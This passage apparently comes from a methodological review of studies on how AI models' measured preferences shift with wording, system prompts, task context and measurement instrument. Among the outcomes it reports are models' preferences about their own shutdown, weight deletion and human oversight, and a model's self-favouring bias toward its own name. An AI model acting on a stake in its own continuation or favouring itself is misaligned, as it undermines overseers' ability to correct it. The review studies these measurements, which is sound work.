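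The plots pool the results for all ten instructions, so they show the effect of the system prompt but not the separate effect of the instruction. The text lists Llama both among the models that became more generous and among those that did not change significantly. The evidence is clearer for Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, which became more generous with both DeepSeek's and Grok's prompts.

Gemini also gave away far more when the instruction expressed the sum in "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin".

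Telling a model in the system prompt which model it is can move a rate across almost its whole range. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and had them write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. The score is the percentage of words placed in favour of the model's actual name. With no system prompt, GPT-4o scored 52.7%, close to an even split. It scored 94.3% with one added line identifying it as ChatGPT, and 0.2% with a line identifying it as Gemini. Each condition had 240 calls.

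These system prompts contain different information, so the shifts of 42 and 53 points are not effects of paraphrasing. A follow-up comes closer to separating information from phrasing. Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was *not* Gemini, in three ways:

| System prompt, in outline | Words placed in favour of GPT |
|---|---|
| Not Gemini Flash, but a different prominent model not trained by Google | 77.1% |
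| Not Gemini Flash, but a major model from a different family, not trained by Google | 81.6% |
| Not Gemini Flash or any other model trained by Google | 37.8% |

The rates differ by up to 44 points, and most of that difference seems to come from information missing from the third prompt. The first two prompts tell the model that it is an important model from elsewhere, and the third does not. The rates for the first two differ by only 4.5 points. The same two wordings also stayed within 5 points of each other in the other three comparisons, where Lehr and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash or named ChatGPT instead.

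### Small shifts, and shifts too uncertain to detect

Lehr and colleagues also reworded the instruction for the word task in three ways and ran 240 calls for each combination of wording, model and stated identity. They call the results exceptionally robust, because models told their true identity always favoured it far more than models told a false one. The rates still varied with the wording. Across the three wordings, GPT-4o scored 92.3%, 96.5% and 84.6% when told that it was ChatGPT, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 98.0%, 92.2% and 86.7% when told that it was Gemini.

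The original experiment ran months earlier, so changes in the models could explain some of the difference between its rates and the later ones, but not the differences among the new wordings, which were tested within two days of each other. The 11.9-point gap between GPT-4o's second and third wordings comes from tests run on the same day, and its 95% interval, calculated from the published effect sizes, is about 7 to 17 points.

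Two of the three wordings left out a request not to answer randomly. This omission doesn't explain the pattern, because Gemini's highest score came from a wording without the request.

The most careful test of paraphrasing, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found no reliable shift. Its benchmark, ProtectionBench, has 285 prompts in which a model chooses between helping a person or animal at little risk and saving an object that is about to be damaged. In one prompt, a dog in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour are both out in the rain, and the model has to say which it would move under cover first.

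Li and colleagues had a language model write one paraphrase of each prompt. The paraphrase had to keep the risks, the numbers and the order of the actions, and could not add a moral rule. Two other models separately checked that each paraphrase kept the meaning and constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording. Li and colleagues kept the 262 paraphrases that passed every check and inspected 50 of them by hand. They ran each paraphrase four times on each of four models, which gave 1,048 answers per model to compare with the answers to the original prompts.

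| Model | Person or animal first, original | Paraphrase | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

Every interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no change, but they are also compatible with changes that a researcher would care about. Jev's rate might have fallen by 22 points or risen by nearly 10, and even DeepSeek's estimated fall of 3 points would be a fifth of its original rate. To show that rewording moves a rate by less than 5 points, the whole interval has to lie between −5 and +5, and none does. The intervals for the first three models lie between −10 and +10, but Jev's does not.

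The intervals are wide because the prompts are not independent. Many describe the same physical situation with a different animal or person, so Li and colleagues resampled the 34 situations. If we instead treat Jev's answers as independent, the interval shrinks to about −9.3 to −2.0 and excludes zero. Running the same prompts more times would not settle whether the true value differs from zero, but adding situations would help.

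The design also can't fully measure sensitivity to a template, because each of the 262 prompts received its own paraphrase. If one paraphrase moved the model towards the dog and the next moved it towards the watercolour, the two effects would cancel in the average. When all prompts share a template, the effect of the shared wording remains in the average. The ProtectionBench result is therefore good evidence against a large general effect of paraphrasing on three of the models, but weaker evidence of how far results from two fixed templates could differ.

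Li and colleagues measured a paraphrase baseline, the change that rewording causes when the meaning stays the same. They had models state the risks before choosing, and then edited those statements. When they removed the conclusion about which side was in greater danger, the rate at which the model dots3-note-prev chose the endangered side fell 15.6 points, from 97.1% to 81.5%. Paraphrasing the statements lowered it by 5.7 points, to 91.4%.

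### The shifts side by side

The table gives shifts in percentage points where the published results allow it. Flip shares and consistency scores are not comparable with shifts in a rate.

| Source | What changed | Models | Wordings | Answers | Size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Demberg | Separators or a question mark | Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 50,000 per wording | About 11% of answers flipped |
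| Oh and Demberg | "Case 1/2" to "(A)/(B)" | Llama 3.1 70B; Llama 2 7B | 1 | 50,000 per wording | 20% flipped; 53% flipped |
| Alhetelah and Ahmad | Paraphrased question | 5 | 5 per question | 1,200 per model | About 10% of answers off the majority in the three most consistent models |
| Ensign and colleagues | Order of leaving and continuing | Hermes-3 3B | 2 | 59 prompts, repeated | 48 points |
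| Ensign and colleagues | Description of the way out | Several | 31 across three methods | 10 per prompt in the main benchmark | In plots only |
| Einwiller and colleagues | System prompt | 8 | 8, crossed with 10 instructions | Up to 100 per model and system prompt | In plots only |
| Lehr and colleagues | System prompt that states the true identity | GPT-4o | 1, against none | 240 each | 42 points |
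| Lehr and colleagues | System prompt that rules out an identity | GPT-4o | 3 | 240 each | 44 points; 4.5 between the two closest in meaning |
| Lehr and colleagues | Task instruction | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 240 per cell | Up to 12 points |
| Li and colleagues | Paraphrased question | 4 | 1 per prompt | 1,048 per model and version | −5.6 to +2.1 points, none significant |

The shifts above 40 percentage points come from reordered options or from system prompts with different information. When researchers reworded a question or instruction but kept its meaning similar, rates shifted by about 12 points or less. This is only a rough guide, because few experiments report paraphrase effects as shifts in a rate, and some of the models tested are old or small.

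### Whether the scoring is to blame

Some of the reported sensitivity may come from how researchers score answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 templates on six benchmarks whose questions all have correct answers. They compared rigid scoring methods, such as searching for an answer in a fixed format or comparing the probabilities that the tested model assigned to the listed options, with the verdicts of a language model that read each reply and judged whether it matched the correct answer.

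On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points and the ranking of models became far more stable. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based scorer that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's, so the problem is crude rules rather than rule-based scoring in general.

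Individual answers still changed. People checked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, across all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. This rose to 48% on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark with the least agreement. Hua and colleagues emphasise the other 73%, where correctness never varied. The average can stay stable despite these changes because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

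The argument partly applies to questions without a correct answer. A script that counts only the exact word ACCEPT will miss "I'm happy with this split". If a new wording makes the model write full sentences more often, the measured acceptance rate falls even though the decisions are the same. The false exits that Ensign and colleagues found are scoring errors of this kind, and a better scorer would remove them.

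But much of the stability in *Flaw or Artifact?* depends on the questions having a correct answer. A judge can match both "The capital is Paris" and "Paris" to the same answer key. If the model answers ACCEPT to one version of the budget proposal and REJECT to another, even an excellent judge will record a change, because both replies are clear. Alhetelah and Ahmad allowed only three short answers, yet about a tenth of the answers differed from the majority even in the most consistent models. In the word task, GPT-4o's results moved by 12 points between wordings that offered the same two names.

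As with MMLU, stable accuracy on a benchmark is weak evidence of stable preferences. Oh and Demberg report that models were highly accurate across prompt variations when a driving scenario posed no dilemma, but their answers to dilemmas kept changing. Researchers should fix the scoring first, but the sensitivity to wording that remains is probably real.

### Stable preferences or products of the prompt

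The optimistic interpretation is that a model has coherent preferences and that wording adds noise. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility, or score, to each outcome. Larger models made more coherent choices. When the researchers changed the phrasing of the question or the labels of the options, the fitted utilities remained strongly correlated across versions.

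Other results support this view. Changing the wording affected how often models left conversations but hardly affected which kinds they left. Llama 3.1 70B's results varied much less with wording than Llama 2 7B's. Careful paraphrasing had no clear effect on the models in ProtectionBench. Ensign and colleagues add that people's preferences also depend on how a question is worded, and nobody takes this to mean that people have no preferences.

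Percentages can change even when the utilities under two wordings are strongly correlated. Suppose a new wording halves every difference in utility, and the model's choices follow the usual logistic curve. The ranking of outcomes stays the same and the correlation is perfect, but if the model used to pick an outcome 88% of the time, it now picks it only 73% of the time. A strong correlation therefore supports claims about order much better than claims about absolute rates.

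The opposing interpretation is that the prompt largely creates the preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested surveys of models' cultural values. They found that results were unstable across formats, that a model's closeness to a culture on some issues did not predict its closeness on others, and that instructions to adopt a cultural perspective had erratic effects. If a model held coherent values, its answers to one group of questions should help predict its answers to the rest.

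The renamed options in the driving dilemmas are perhaps the strongest evidence for this second view. Random noise would weaken Llama 2 7B's apparent preferences, but changing the labels reversed nearly all of them. Averaging over many wordings can't correct for this, because a model that responds only to labels will average about 50% in a balanced experiment, which looks the same as considered indifference. In the word task, the problem is different. GPT-4o's almost complete preference between GPT and Gemini was almost completely reversed by one line of the system prompt, so "the model's preference" is undefined until that line is specified.

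Which interpretation fits depends on the model and the question. The prompt explains most of Llama 2 7B's answers to the dilemmas. "Coherent preference plus noise" better describes recent models facing a concrete choice, such as one between a dog and a painting in the rain, although the noise can be several percentage points. The system prompt needs separate treatment in both cases because it can supply facts that change which answer is sensible.

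### Where to expect a large shift

A change in wording moves an acceptance rate more when the model is close to indifferent. If a new wording doubles the odds of acceptance, a rate of 50% rises to 67%, while a rate of 95% rises only to 97.4% and a rate of 2% to 3.9%. At temperature 0 the model always gives its most probable answer, so if the probability of ACCEPT on a single question falls from 52% to 48%, the model goes from always accepting to always rejecting.

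Labels and positions also have more influence when a model is nearly indifferent. One version of OLMo, an open-weight model, had preferences close to zero on many dimensions of the balanced driving dilemmas, and it chose "Case 2" 99% of the time. But a middling rate doesn't always shift much when the wording changes, so researchers can't predict the size of the shift from the rate alone. When Lehr and colleagues told Gemini that it was ChatGPT, its scores with the three reworded instructions were all between 43% and 46%. With its true identity, Gemini's near-perfect score moved by 11 points.

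Forced-choice formats make shifts more likely when none of the options fits. Llama 2 7B often replied that it could not choose between two cases that both involved deaths. Oh and Demberg consider this a good response in principle, but they had to discard such replies and estimate preferences only from those that named a case. Adding an option for indifference would keep these answers in the data, but it would also change the question.

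Refusals, like other discarded replies, change the rate among usable answers. In the original word task, GPT-4o never refused. When Lehr and colleagues added a system-prompt instruction to be neutral, it refused in 91 of 480 calls. Suppose a model accepts the budget proposal 100 times and rejects it 100 times, and a new wording turns 40 of the rejections into refusals. The acceptance rate among usable answers rises from 50% to 62.5%, although the model still accepts the proposal 100 times.

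Questions that give little basis for any answer are risky for a similar reason. The facts in a driving dilemma don't determine whom to save, and a question about the "better" case doesn't define "better". The budget proposal likewise doesn't state what the model's half of the project needs or whether $3,000 would cover the work. It also has an acceptance rate near 60% and permits only two one-word answers. These features make large shifts more likely, so the proposal's acceptance rate probably depends on the template.

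## How far results move when the task or the method of asking changes

Li and colleagues paraphrased the prompts of ProtectionBench but kept the model's task the same, which was to read about a situation and pick an action. A stable rate in such a test shows that phrasing matters little for that task, but the model might show different preferences when writing a news article or when asked for a price.

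Suppose three paraphrases of the budget proposal give acceptance rates of 61, 62 and 63% in one task, and 44, 45 and 46% when the proposal comes up while the model is writing up a project meeting. The rate varies by only 2 points within each task, so the proposal passes a paraphrase test in both, but each paraphrase's rate differs by 17 points between the tasks.

*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose between pairs of films, and the choices were turned into rankings. Four large models ranked the films in much the same order under similar wordings of the preference question, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Repeated runs of one wording agreed about as closely. Asking which film would suit an audience produced a different ranking.

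### The same choice inside five tasks

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the deployment context in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They collected over 1.2 million pairwise choices from five models: two sizes of Llama, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the neutral context, the model only had to compare two options and choose. In the other four, it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. The researchers named the task in one line before the options, and in one line after them told the model to carry it out and commit to an option. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens first.

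The first experiment used 15 countries and six questions. Four of the questions were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two, on democracy and life expectancy, had factual answers. The models judged all 105 pairs of countries 20 times per question and context, with the countries in both orders.

For each of six questions, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether two contexts led to different winners across the 105 pairs. Five contexts make 10 pairs of contexts, so there were 60 comparisons per model. On Llama 3.3 70B, 22 of the 60 showed a significant difference. The researchers then reworded the two lines that set the task, for example replacing "writing a reddit post" with "composing a reddit post", and compared the old and new wording within each context. Only 3 of these 30 comparisons showed a significant difference. When they changed the temperature, 8 of 150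 comparisons did.

A test at the usual 5% level finds a significant difference in about one comparison in 20 even when nothing has changed. Chance alone would therefore produce about 1.5 significant differences in the 30 wording comparisons, 7.5 in the 150 temperature comparisons and 3 in the 60 context comparisons. Only the context comparisons produced far more than that.

Other measures on the same model give a similar picture:

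| Measure, Llama 3.3 70B | New wording | New context |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with different winners | 3 of 30 (10%) | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Significant changes in a country's rank | 40 of 450 (8.9%) | 320 of 900 (35.6%) |
| Largest shift in the North–South gap, matters of taste | 0.33 places | 2.01 places |

An earlier audit of GPT-4o mini, by Kerche and colleagues, had described a bias towards the Global North as a built-in feature of the model. The North–South gap is the average rank of the eight countries from the Global South minus that of the seven from the Global North, so a positive gap favours the North. On matters of taste, Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of 2.68 places in the neutral context and 0.67 when it was writing a vlog script. For all five models, the gap was above the model's own average in the neutral context and below it in the vlog.

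The number of significant comparisons is a poor guide to the size of an effect. When Trhlik and colleagues made Llama 3.3 70B answer without reasoning, the number of significant context comparisons rose from 22 to 41 out of 60, but the difference between the neutral and vlog gaps fell from 2.01 places to 0.97. The model gave more consistent answers when the order of the options was swapped, which made smaller differences easier to detect.

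The paraphrase test was also narrow. It used one rewording on one model and changed only the lines that set the task, not the question about the countries. After correction for multiple testing, 40 changes in rank were still significant, so the rewording did have a small effect. It mattered much less than these contexts, but that does not mean paraphrasing is harmless in general.

### Utilities and exchange rates

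The second experiment followed the method that Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They assumed that a model's valuation of an outcome varies a little from one choice to the next. Each outcome x therefore has an average utility μx and a spread σx, and its utility on a given occasion comes from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility on that occasion. This is a Thurstonian model, and it gives the probability of picking x over y as

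P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1.0, y has 0.4 and both have a variance σ² of 0.5, the distance is 0.6 and the model picks x about 73% of the time. Researchers work backwards. They observe how often the model picks each outcome and search for the utilities and spreads that best fit those choices.

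Adding 10 to every utility would leave every probability the same, so the scale has no natural zero. Trhlik and colleagues gave the outcome "no change" a utility of zero in every context, which let them divide one utility by another to get an exchange rate. Suppose that in the neutral context, preventing a death has a utility of 1.8 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1.2. The exchange rate is then 1.5. If the utilities are 1.5 and 0.6 in the context of a Reddit post, the rate there is 2.5, which is about 1.67 times the neutral rate.

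Researchers fitted utilities to five models' choices among 50 outcomes in each of five contexts. The outcomes included sums of money, deaths prevented in seven world regions, animals saved, nuclear war and the model's own shutdown. The rankings of all 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the models. The medians for individual models ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

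Both results can be true because a rank correlation over 50 outcomes stays high even when many of them move a few places. If 48 of the outcomes each moved by four places, the correlation would still be about 0.96. Many comparisons are also easy, since no change of context will put nuclear war above a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Among the human-life outcomes alone, the correlation for Qwen fell to 0.42 between its two least similar contexts. An exchange rate can also change while the order stays the same, as in the example above, where preventing the death still ranks above the money.

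Some changes in ranking matter for safety research. In school essays, for six of the seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in vlog scripts and for none in the other contexts.

The factor of 2.47 needs more caution than the rankings. It divides the largest of five exchange rates by the smallest, so it is larger than the typical shift between two contexts, which was 1.55. Ratios also become unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. If receiving $1 has a utility of 0.10 in one context and 0.05 in another, every exchange rate against it doubles. This probably accounts for much of the extreme tail, where one pair in 20 shifted by a factor of about 38 or more. Sampling noise alone would push the factor above 1, and the 2.47 has no paraphrase baseline because Trhlik and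 colleagues ran their paraphrase test only on the countries. Reasoning also seems to increase the factor, since Qwen's median was 2.33 with reasoning and 1.36 without.

Nor does the factor mean that a model would trade 2.47 times as many lives. To calculate numbers of lives, Mazeika and colleagues used a different method. They asked about various quantities of each good and fitted a curve on which utility rises with the logarithm of the quantity:

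U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

They then found the quantities at which two goods have equal utility. If a is 0.5 for both goods and one unit of X has 0.6 more utility than one unit of Y, one X is worth e^(0.6/0.5), or about 3.3, units of Y. If the gap is 0.9, one X is worth about 6 units. The estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan comes from curves of this kind. Trhlik and colleagues did not measure how far such estimates move between contexts, because their exchange rates are ratios of utilities.

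### Whether a neutral prompt is neutral

Most preference experiments use something like the neutral context. Mazeika and colleagues varied phrasing, labels and irrelevant text in their robustness checks, but never gave the model another task. Trhlik and colleagues argue that the neutral prompt is also a context, and often an unusual one.

The claim that a neutral prompt is itself a context is well supported. Even with no stated task, a model's answer must have some intended reader, tone and purpose. In the neutral context, the models reasoned in a formal style and hedged more than in any other context. Their preferences also differed from those in other contexts, with the North–South gap at the northern end of its range.

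Whether the neutral prompt is unusual depends on the other contexts in the comparison. In the utility experiment, outcomes moved by an average of 2.7 places between the neutral context and another one. The average was 3.0 for Reddit and about 2.3 for news, school and vlog. But the neutral context is the only one of the five that doesn't ask for a piece of writing. In a set of coding, customer service and purchasing tasks, a vlog script might be the unusual one. Trhlik and colleagues also had nine models write free-form texts, which they scored for emotion and personality. In that experiment, the models ranked in much the same order in the neutral context as in the others, and the vlog was the outlier.

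The 62% acceptance rate in the budget experiment applies when the model has no other work to do. The rate could be higher or lower for a purchasing agent that receives the same offer halfway through a long procurement job.

### Voting on a price and naming one

The same model can give inconsistent dollar values when the method of asking changes. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave six models a survey that economists had written to put a dollar value on cleaner rivers and lakes. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for a clean-up policy that would cost it a yearly tax, varied from $20 to $3,000, for five years. If the advice changes from yes to no as the tax rises, the tax at which it changes is roughly the model's estimate of what the policy is worth to the household.

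For a household with an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 runs of the first round, including every run with a tax of $3,000. When Alexander and Kling asked for the highest tax worth paying, its median answers were between $575 and $1,650, depending on the policy. Those limits imply voting no at $3,000, even though the household in this version had a higher income, $100,000, which should have raised the answers.

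The votes may reflect a tendency to answer "yes" more than a view about water. Alexander and Kling always listed "No" first and did not test the reverse order. Answers to the open question were also unstable, since Haiku's were 2.8 times as high when it could reason before naming a figure. They asked only the four older models this question, so they couldn't check whether the newest two, whose votes did respond sensibly to price, would contradict themselves in the same way.

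In the budget experiment, too, a model that accepts $3,000 in most runs might still name $4,000 as the lowest share it would accept.

### How generalisability theory divides up a score

A contradiction in one survey doesn't show how common such contradictions are. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) studied the problem across 15 outcomes that might matter for a model's welfare, such as shutdown, repetitive work and losing its memory between conversations. Earlier experiments had reached conflicting results, but they differed in their models and outcomes as well as the instruments they used to measure preferences, so nobody could identify the cause. Hung kept the outcomes and the eight models fixed and varied only the instrument. Running each combination of model, instrument and outcome five times produced 11,400 scored answers.

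| Instrument | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one of two described states of the world | Thurstonian utility |
| Self-prediction | Predicts which of two states it is about to pick | Thurstonian utility |
| Numerical ramp | Collects points while a cost attached to them rises in numbered steps | Step at which it gives up the points |
| Verbal ramp | The same, with the steps described in words | Step at which it gives up the points |
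| Exchange rate | States the rate at which one outcome trades against another | Logarithm of the rate |

These scores have different units, so Hung standardised them. The 15 scores for each model and instrument were rescaled to the same average and spread, which leaves only differences in their pattern across the outcomes.

Hung then applied generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s to work out how dependable a test score is. The researcher first decides what to measure and which conditions of measurement, called facets, could have been different. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, for instance, measures people's creativity, and its facets are the raters, the types of task and the individual items. A facet is random if the researcher wants conclusions to apply beyond the levels in the experiment, as *Modern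 applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* explains. Hung wanted to measure each model's pattern of preferences across the outcomes, and treated the instruments and the repeats as random facets because a claim about a model should hold for other instruments and other runs.

The next step is to divide the variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are, among its sources. The example below shows the difference between two sources that are easy to confuse. Suppose each score shows how far a model places free time above shutdown.

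| | Stable case, forced choice | Stable case, ramp | Unstable case, forced choice | Unstable case, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Model B | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In the stable case, the models differ in the same way under both instruments, so the difference belongs to the model-by-outcome component. In the unstable case, the difference is just as large but reverses when the instrument changes, so it belongs to the model-by-instrument-by-outcome component.

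Hung's real data gave these components:

| Component | What it captures | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Pattern common to all models and instruments | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Instrument by outcome | Pattern that an instrument produces in all models | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model by outcome | A model's own pattern, the same under every instrument | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Model by instrument by outcome | A model's own pattern under one instrument | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
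| Residual | Differences between repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

The headline figure uses only the two components that distinguish one model's pattern from another's:

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876, or 87.6%

Of the variance specific to a model's pattern, 87.6% changes with the instrument and 12.4% stays the same. Together, these two components make up only about a fifth of the total variance.

The same calculation would give more than zero even if the instrument had no effect, because its components are estimated from limited data. Hung simulated 200 experiments in which each model's underlying preferences stayed the same across all five instruments. The calculation gave an average of 27.8% in these simulations and never more than 44.2%.

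The last step is to ask how well a new set of instruments and repeats would reproduce the models' patterns. The generalisability coefficient answers this on a scale from 0 to 1. With i instruments and r repeats on each, it is

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/i + 0.3279/(i × r))

Adding instruments shrinks both unwanted terms, while adding repeats shrinks only the last. With the five instruments and five repeats Hung used, the coefficient is 0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131), or 0.348. With one instrument and one repeat, it is 0.051. Hung estimates that reaching 0.80, a conventional standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments.

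Hung compares 0.051 with the single-instrument designs in published work. This comparison is too harsh, because few researchers ask each question only once. With one instrument and five repeats, the coefficient is 0.096. With unlimited repeats, the last term disappears and the coefficient reaches 0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.1963), or 0.124. This is the 12.4% left over from the headline figure, and it is the maximum for one instrument, however many times it is run. Repeating a single wording has the same limitation.

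### Where the instruments agreed

Hung's five instruments fall into groups that give similar results. Averaged over all eight models, the patterns from forced choice and self-prediction had a correlation of 0.99, and those from the two ramps had a correlation of 0.86. Forced choice had no correlation with the numerical ramp (0.01) and a weak negative one with the verbal ramp (−0.29). Agreement between forced choice and self-prediction therefore doesn't show whether a ramp would agree with them.

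A few outcomes had higher coefficients with five instruments and five repeats: 0.894 for human oversight, 0.769 for criticism and 0.746 for the properties of a successor model. A model that scored human oversight higher than other models did on one instrument tended to do so on the others. But the components for human oversight imply a coefficient of only about 0.63 for one instrument with five repeats. Hung concludes that another instrument would reproduce a finding on whether a model would rather keep or lose human oversight. The coefficient supports a narrower conclusion, because standardised scores show only where oversight falls among the 15 outcomes, not whether the model likes or dislikes it.

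The coefficient was zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and memory between conversations. This doesn't mean that the models were indifferent, because the coefficient would also be zero if all five models in the analysis rejected weight deletion equally strongly and so did not differ consistently.

A comparison between two outcomes can fail to hold when the instrument changes, because an instrument's quirks don't always affect both outcomes equally. For example, a finding that models avoid shutdown more strongly than repetitive work might depend on the instrument used. In Hung's data, the quirks often didn't cancel out, although every outcome had the same prompt format within each instrument. Even in the pattern common to all the models, more variance changed with the instrument (0.3124) than stayed the same (0.1883). Hung did not vary a condition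 such as the identity of a proposer, so the result doesn't show whether comparisons between such conditions would fail too.

The 87.6% figure has several weaknesses. The calculation needs a score in every cell, so Hung dropped three of the eight models because they had gaps. Hermes often ran past its length limit, Llama was missing some cells, and Claude refused 18.4% of questions and gave an exchange rate of exactly zero in every answer that could be scored. The figure therefore excludes the only model in the set whose developer publishes welfare assessments, Claude. Gemini was kept although 96% of its exchange rates were zero. Standardising stretches its few nonzero rates to the same spread as a real pattern of preferences, which could exaggerate the effect of the instrument.

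The verbal ramp may also be scored in the wrong direction, which would make some of the disagreement a scoring error. Hung had to write the wording for its favourable end because the source had only an unfavourable version, and both negative correlations between instruments involve this ramp. But neither the ramp nor the exchange-rate question can explain the main result, because the figure stayed between 81.3% and 93.4% when Hung removed any one instrument.

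A harder problem is that the instruments involve different tasks. The ramp prompts include an instruction to collect as many points as possible, so a model that keeps collecting may just be following instructions. For four of the outcomes, the steps of the verbal ramp stand for probability, delay, duration or number instead of intensity. Giving up the points at the fifth step therefore means different things for different outcomes, so even a perfectly consistent respondent could rank the outcomes differently on the ramp than in its forced choices. Removing those four outcomes lowered the figure to 77.7%. Hung also used only one wording for each instrument, so the effect of the instrument includes the effect of its wording.

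Standardising removes differences in overall level between instruments, so Hung's analysis would not detect a shift that made a model 20 points more willing to accept all 15 outcomes. The result concerns only the order and relative spacing of the outcomes, and absolute rates could be more stable or less stable than these. It is good evidence that, for these five models, the ranking of welfare outcomes from one instrument does little to predict the ranking from another, but the exact percentage depends heavily on the choice of instruments.

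### When models may decline to choose

All of these pairwise questions force the model to pick a side. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when it doesn't have to. They compared the stated and revealed preferences of 24 models. For stated preferences, they asked which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority when they conflict. For revealed preferences, they presented 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions and counted a win for the values behind the action the model chose. Each method ranks 16 values, and the correlation between the two rankings shows how well the model's choices match its stated priorities.

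They ran the comparison with and without two extra answers, "equal" and "depends", and left those neutral answers out of the rankings.

| Stated preferences | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher, for example from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

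Stated rankings match the choices in the dilemmas more closely when models can give a neutral answer, because this removes weak preferences. Under forced choice, a model with no preference between privacy and creativity must still pick one, and that pick counts as much as a strong preference.

When the dilemmas included a neutral option, some models chose it in nearly all of them, which removes most of the data. If a model is neutral in 95% of the dilemmas, only 150 decisions are left to rank 16 values, and those come only from the dilemmas where it happened to give a firm answer. A correlation near zero between the stated and revealed rankings then mainly shows that the revealed ranking is unreliable, and is not evidence that the model acts against its stated values.

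The answer options also affected whether more capable models appeared more consistent. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models had better-matched rankings when only the stated-preference questions allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58). The correlation was −0.2 when all questions forced a choice and −0.04 when all questions allowed neutral answers, and neither was significant.

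### What kind of property a measured preference is

There is reason to doubt that the prompt largely creates the preference, although some of these results seem to support that view and Mahajan and colleagues come close to it when they describe many preferences as indeterminate. Someone with firm values can sensibly answer "it depends", since whether privacy should outweigh truthfulness does depend on the case. And if the answers were arbitrary, the shifts between contexts should have no common direction, but all five models in the country experiment moved the same way between the neutral prompt and the vlog. On Llama 3.3 70B, the difference persisted under a new wording.

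Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has a family of preferences, one for each context. The consistent direction of the shifts fits this conclusion well, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the model has a single disposition to write what suits the task. The model writes a vlog script for someone else to read out, and a ghostwriter with fixed preferences would also praise different countries for different clients. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate a change in preferences from a change in the model's prediction of what the user expects.

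The third possibility, which the Thurstonian model assumes, is that a language model has a single preference that is measured badly. Different kinds of measurement should then agree at least weakly, and averaging many of them should reveal the underlying preference. Results for human oversight fit this pattern, as do results for extremes such as nuclear war across contexts. The lack of any relation between forced choice and the numerical ramp is hard to reconcile with a single preference, but it doesn't rule one out, because a method can be wrong in the same way every time. For example, Haiku voted yes every time, but its votes were probably a poor measure of what it would advise a household to pay.

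Testing whether a preference measured in one context predicts other behaviour in that context would help to decide between these views. If a model ranks Brazil first when writing vlog scripts, and also recommends Brazil when a vlogger asks where to film, the ranking describes how the model acts in that setting. A ranking that predicts only further choices between pairs of countries reflects the method of asking instead. Neither of the two large experiments could test this, because Trhlik and colleagues varied the context but used pairwise choice throughout, while Hung varied the method of asking in a single context.

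Whether a model's preference is the same across contexts affects how researchers should combine their results. If it is the same and the measurements are just noisy, averaging over contexts and instruments gives a better estimate of it. If the preference really differs between contexts, the average may not describe any situation the model encounters. For example, if a model's acceptance rate is 60% in one task and 20% in another, a company would be wrong to expect 40% in either.

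## Why a difference can survive when the rates do not

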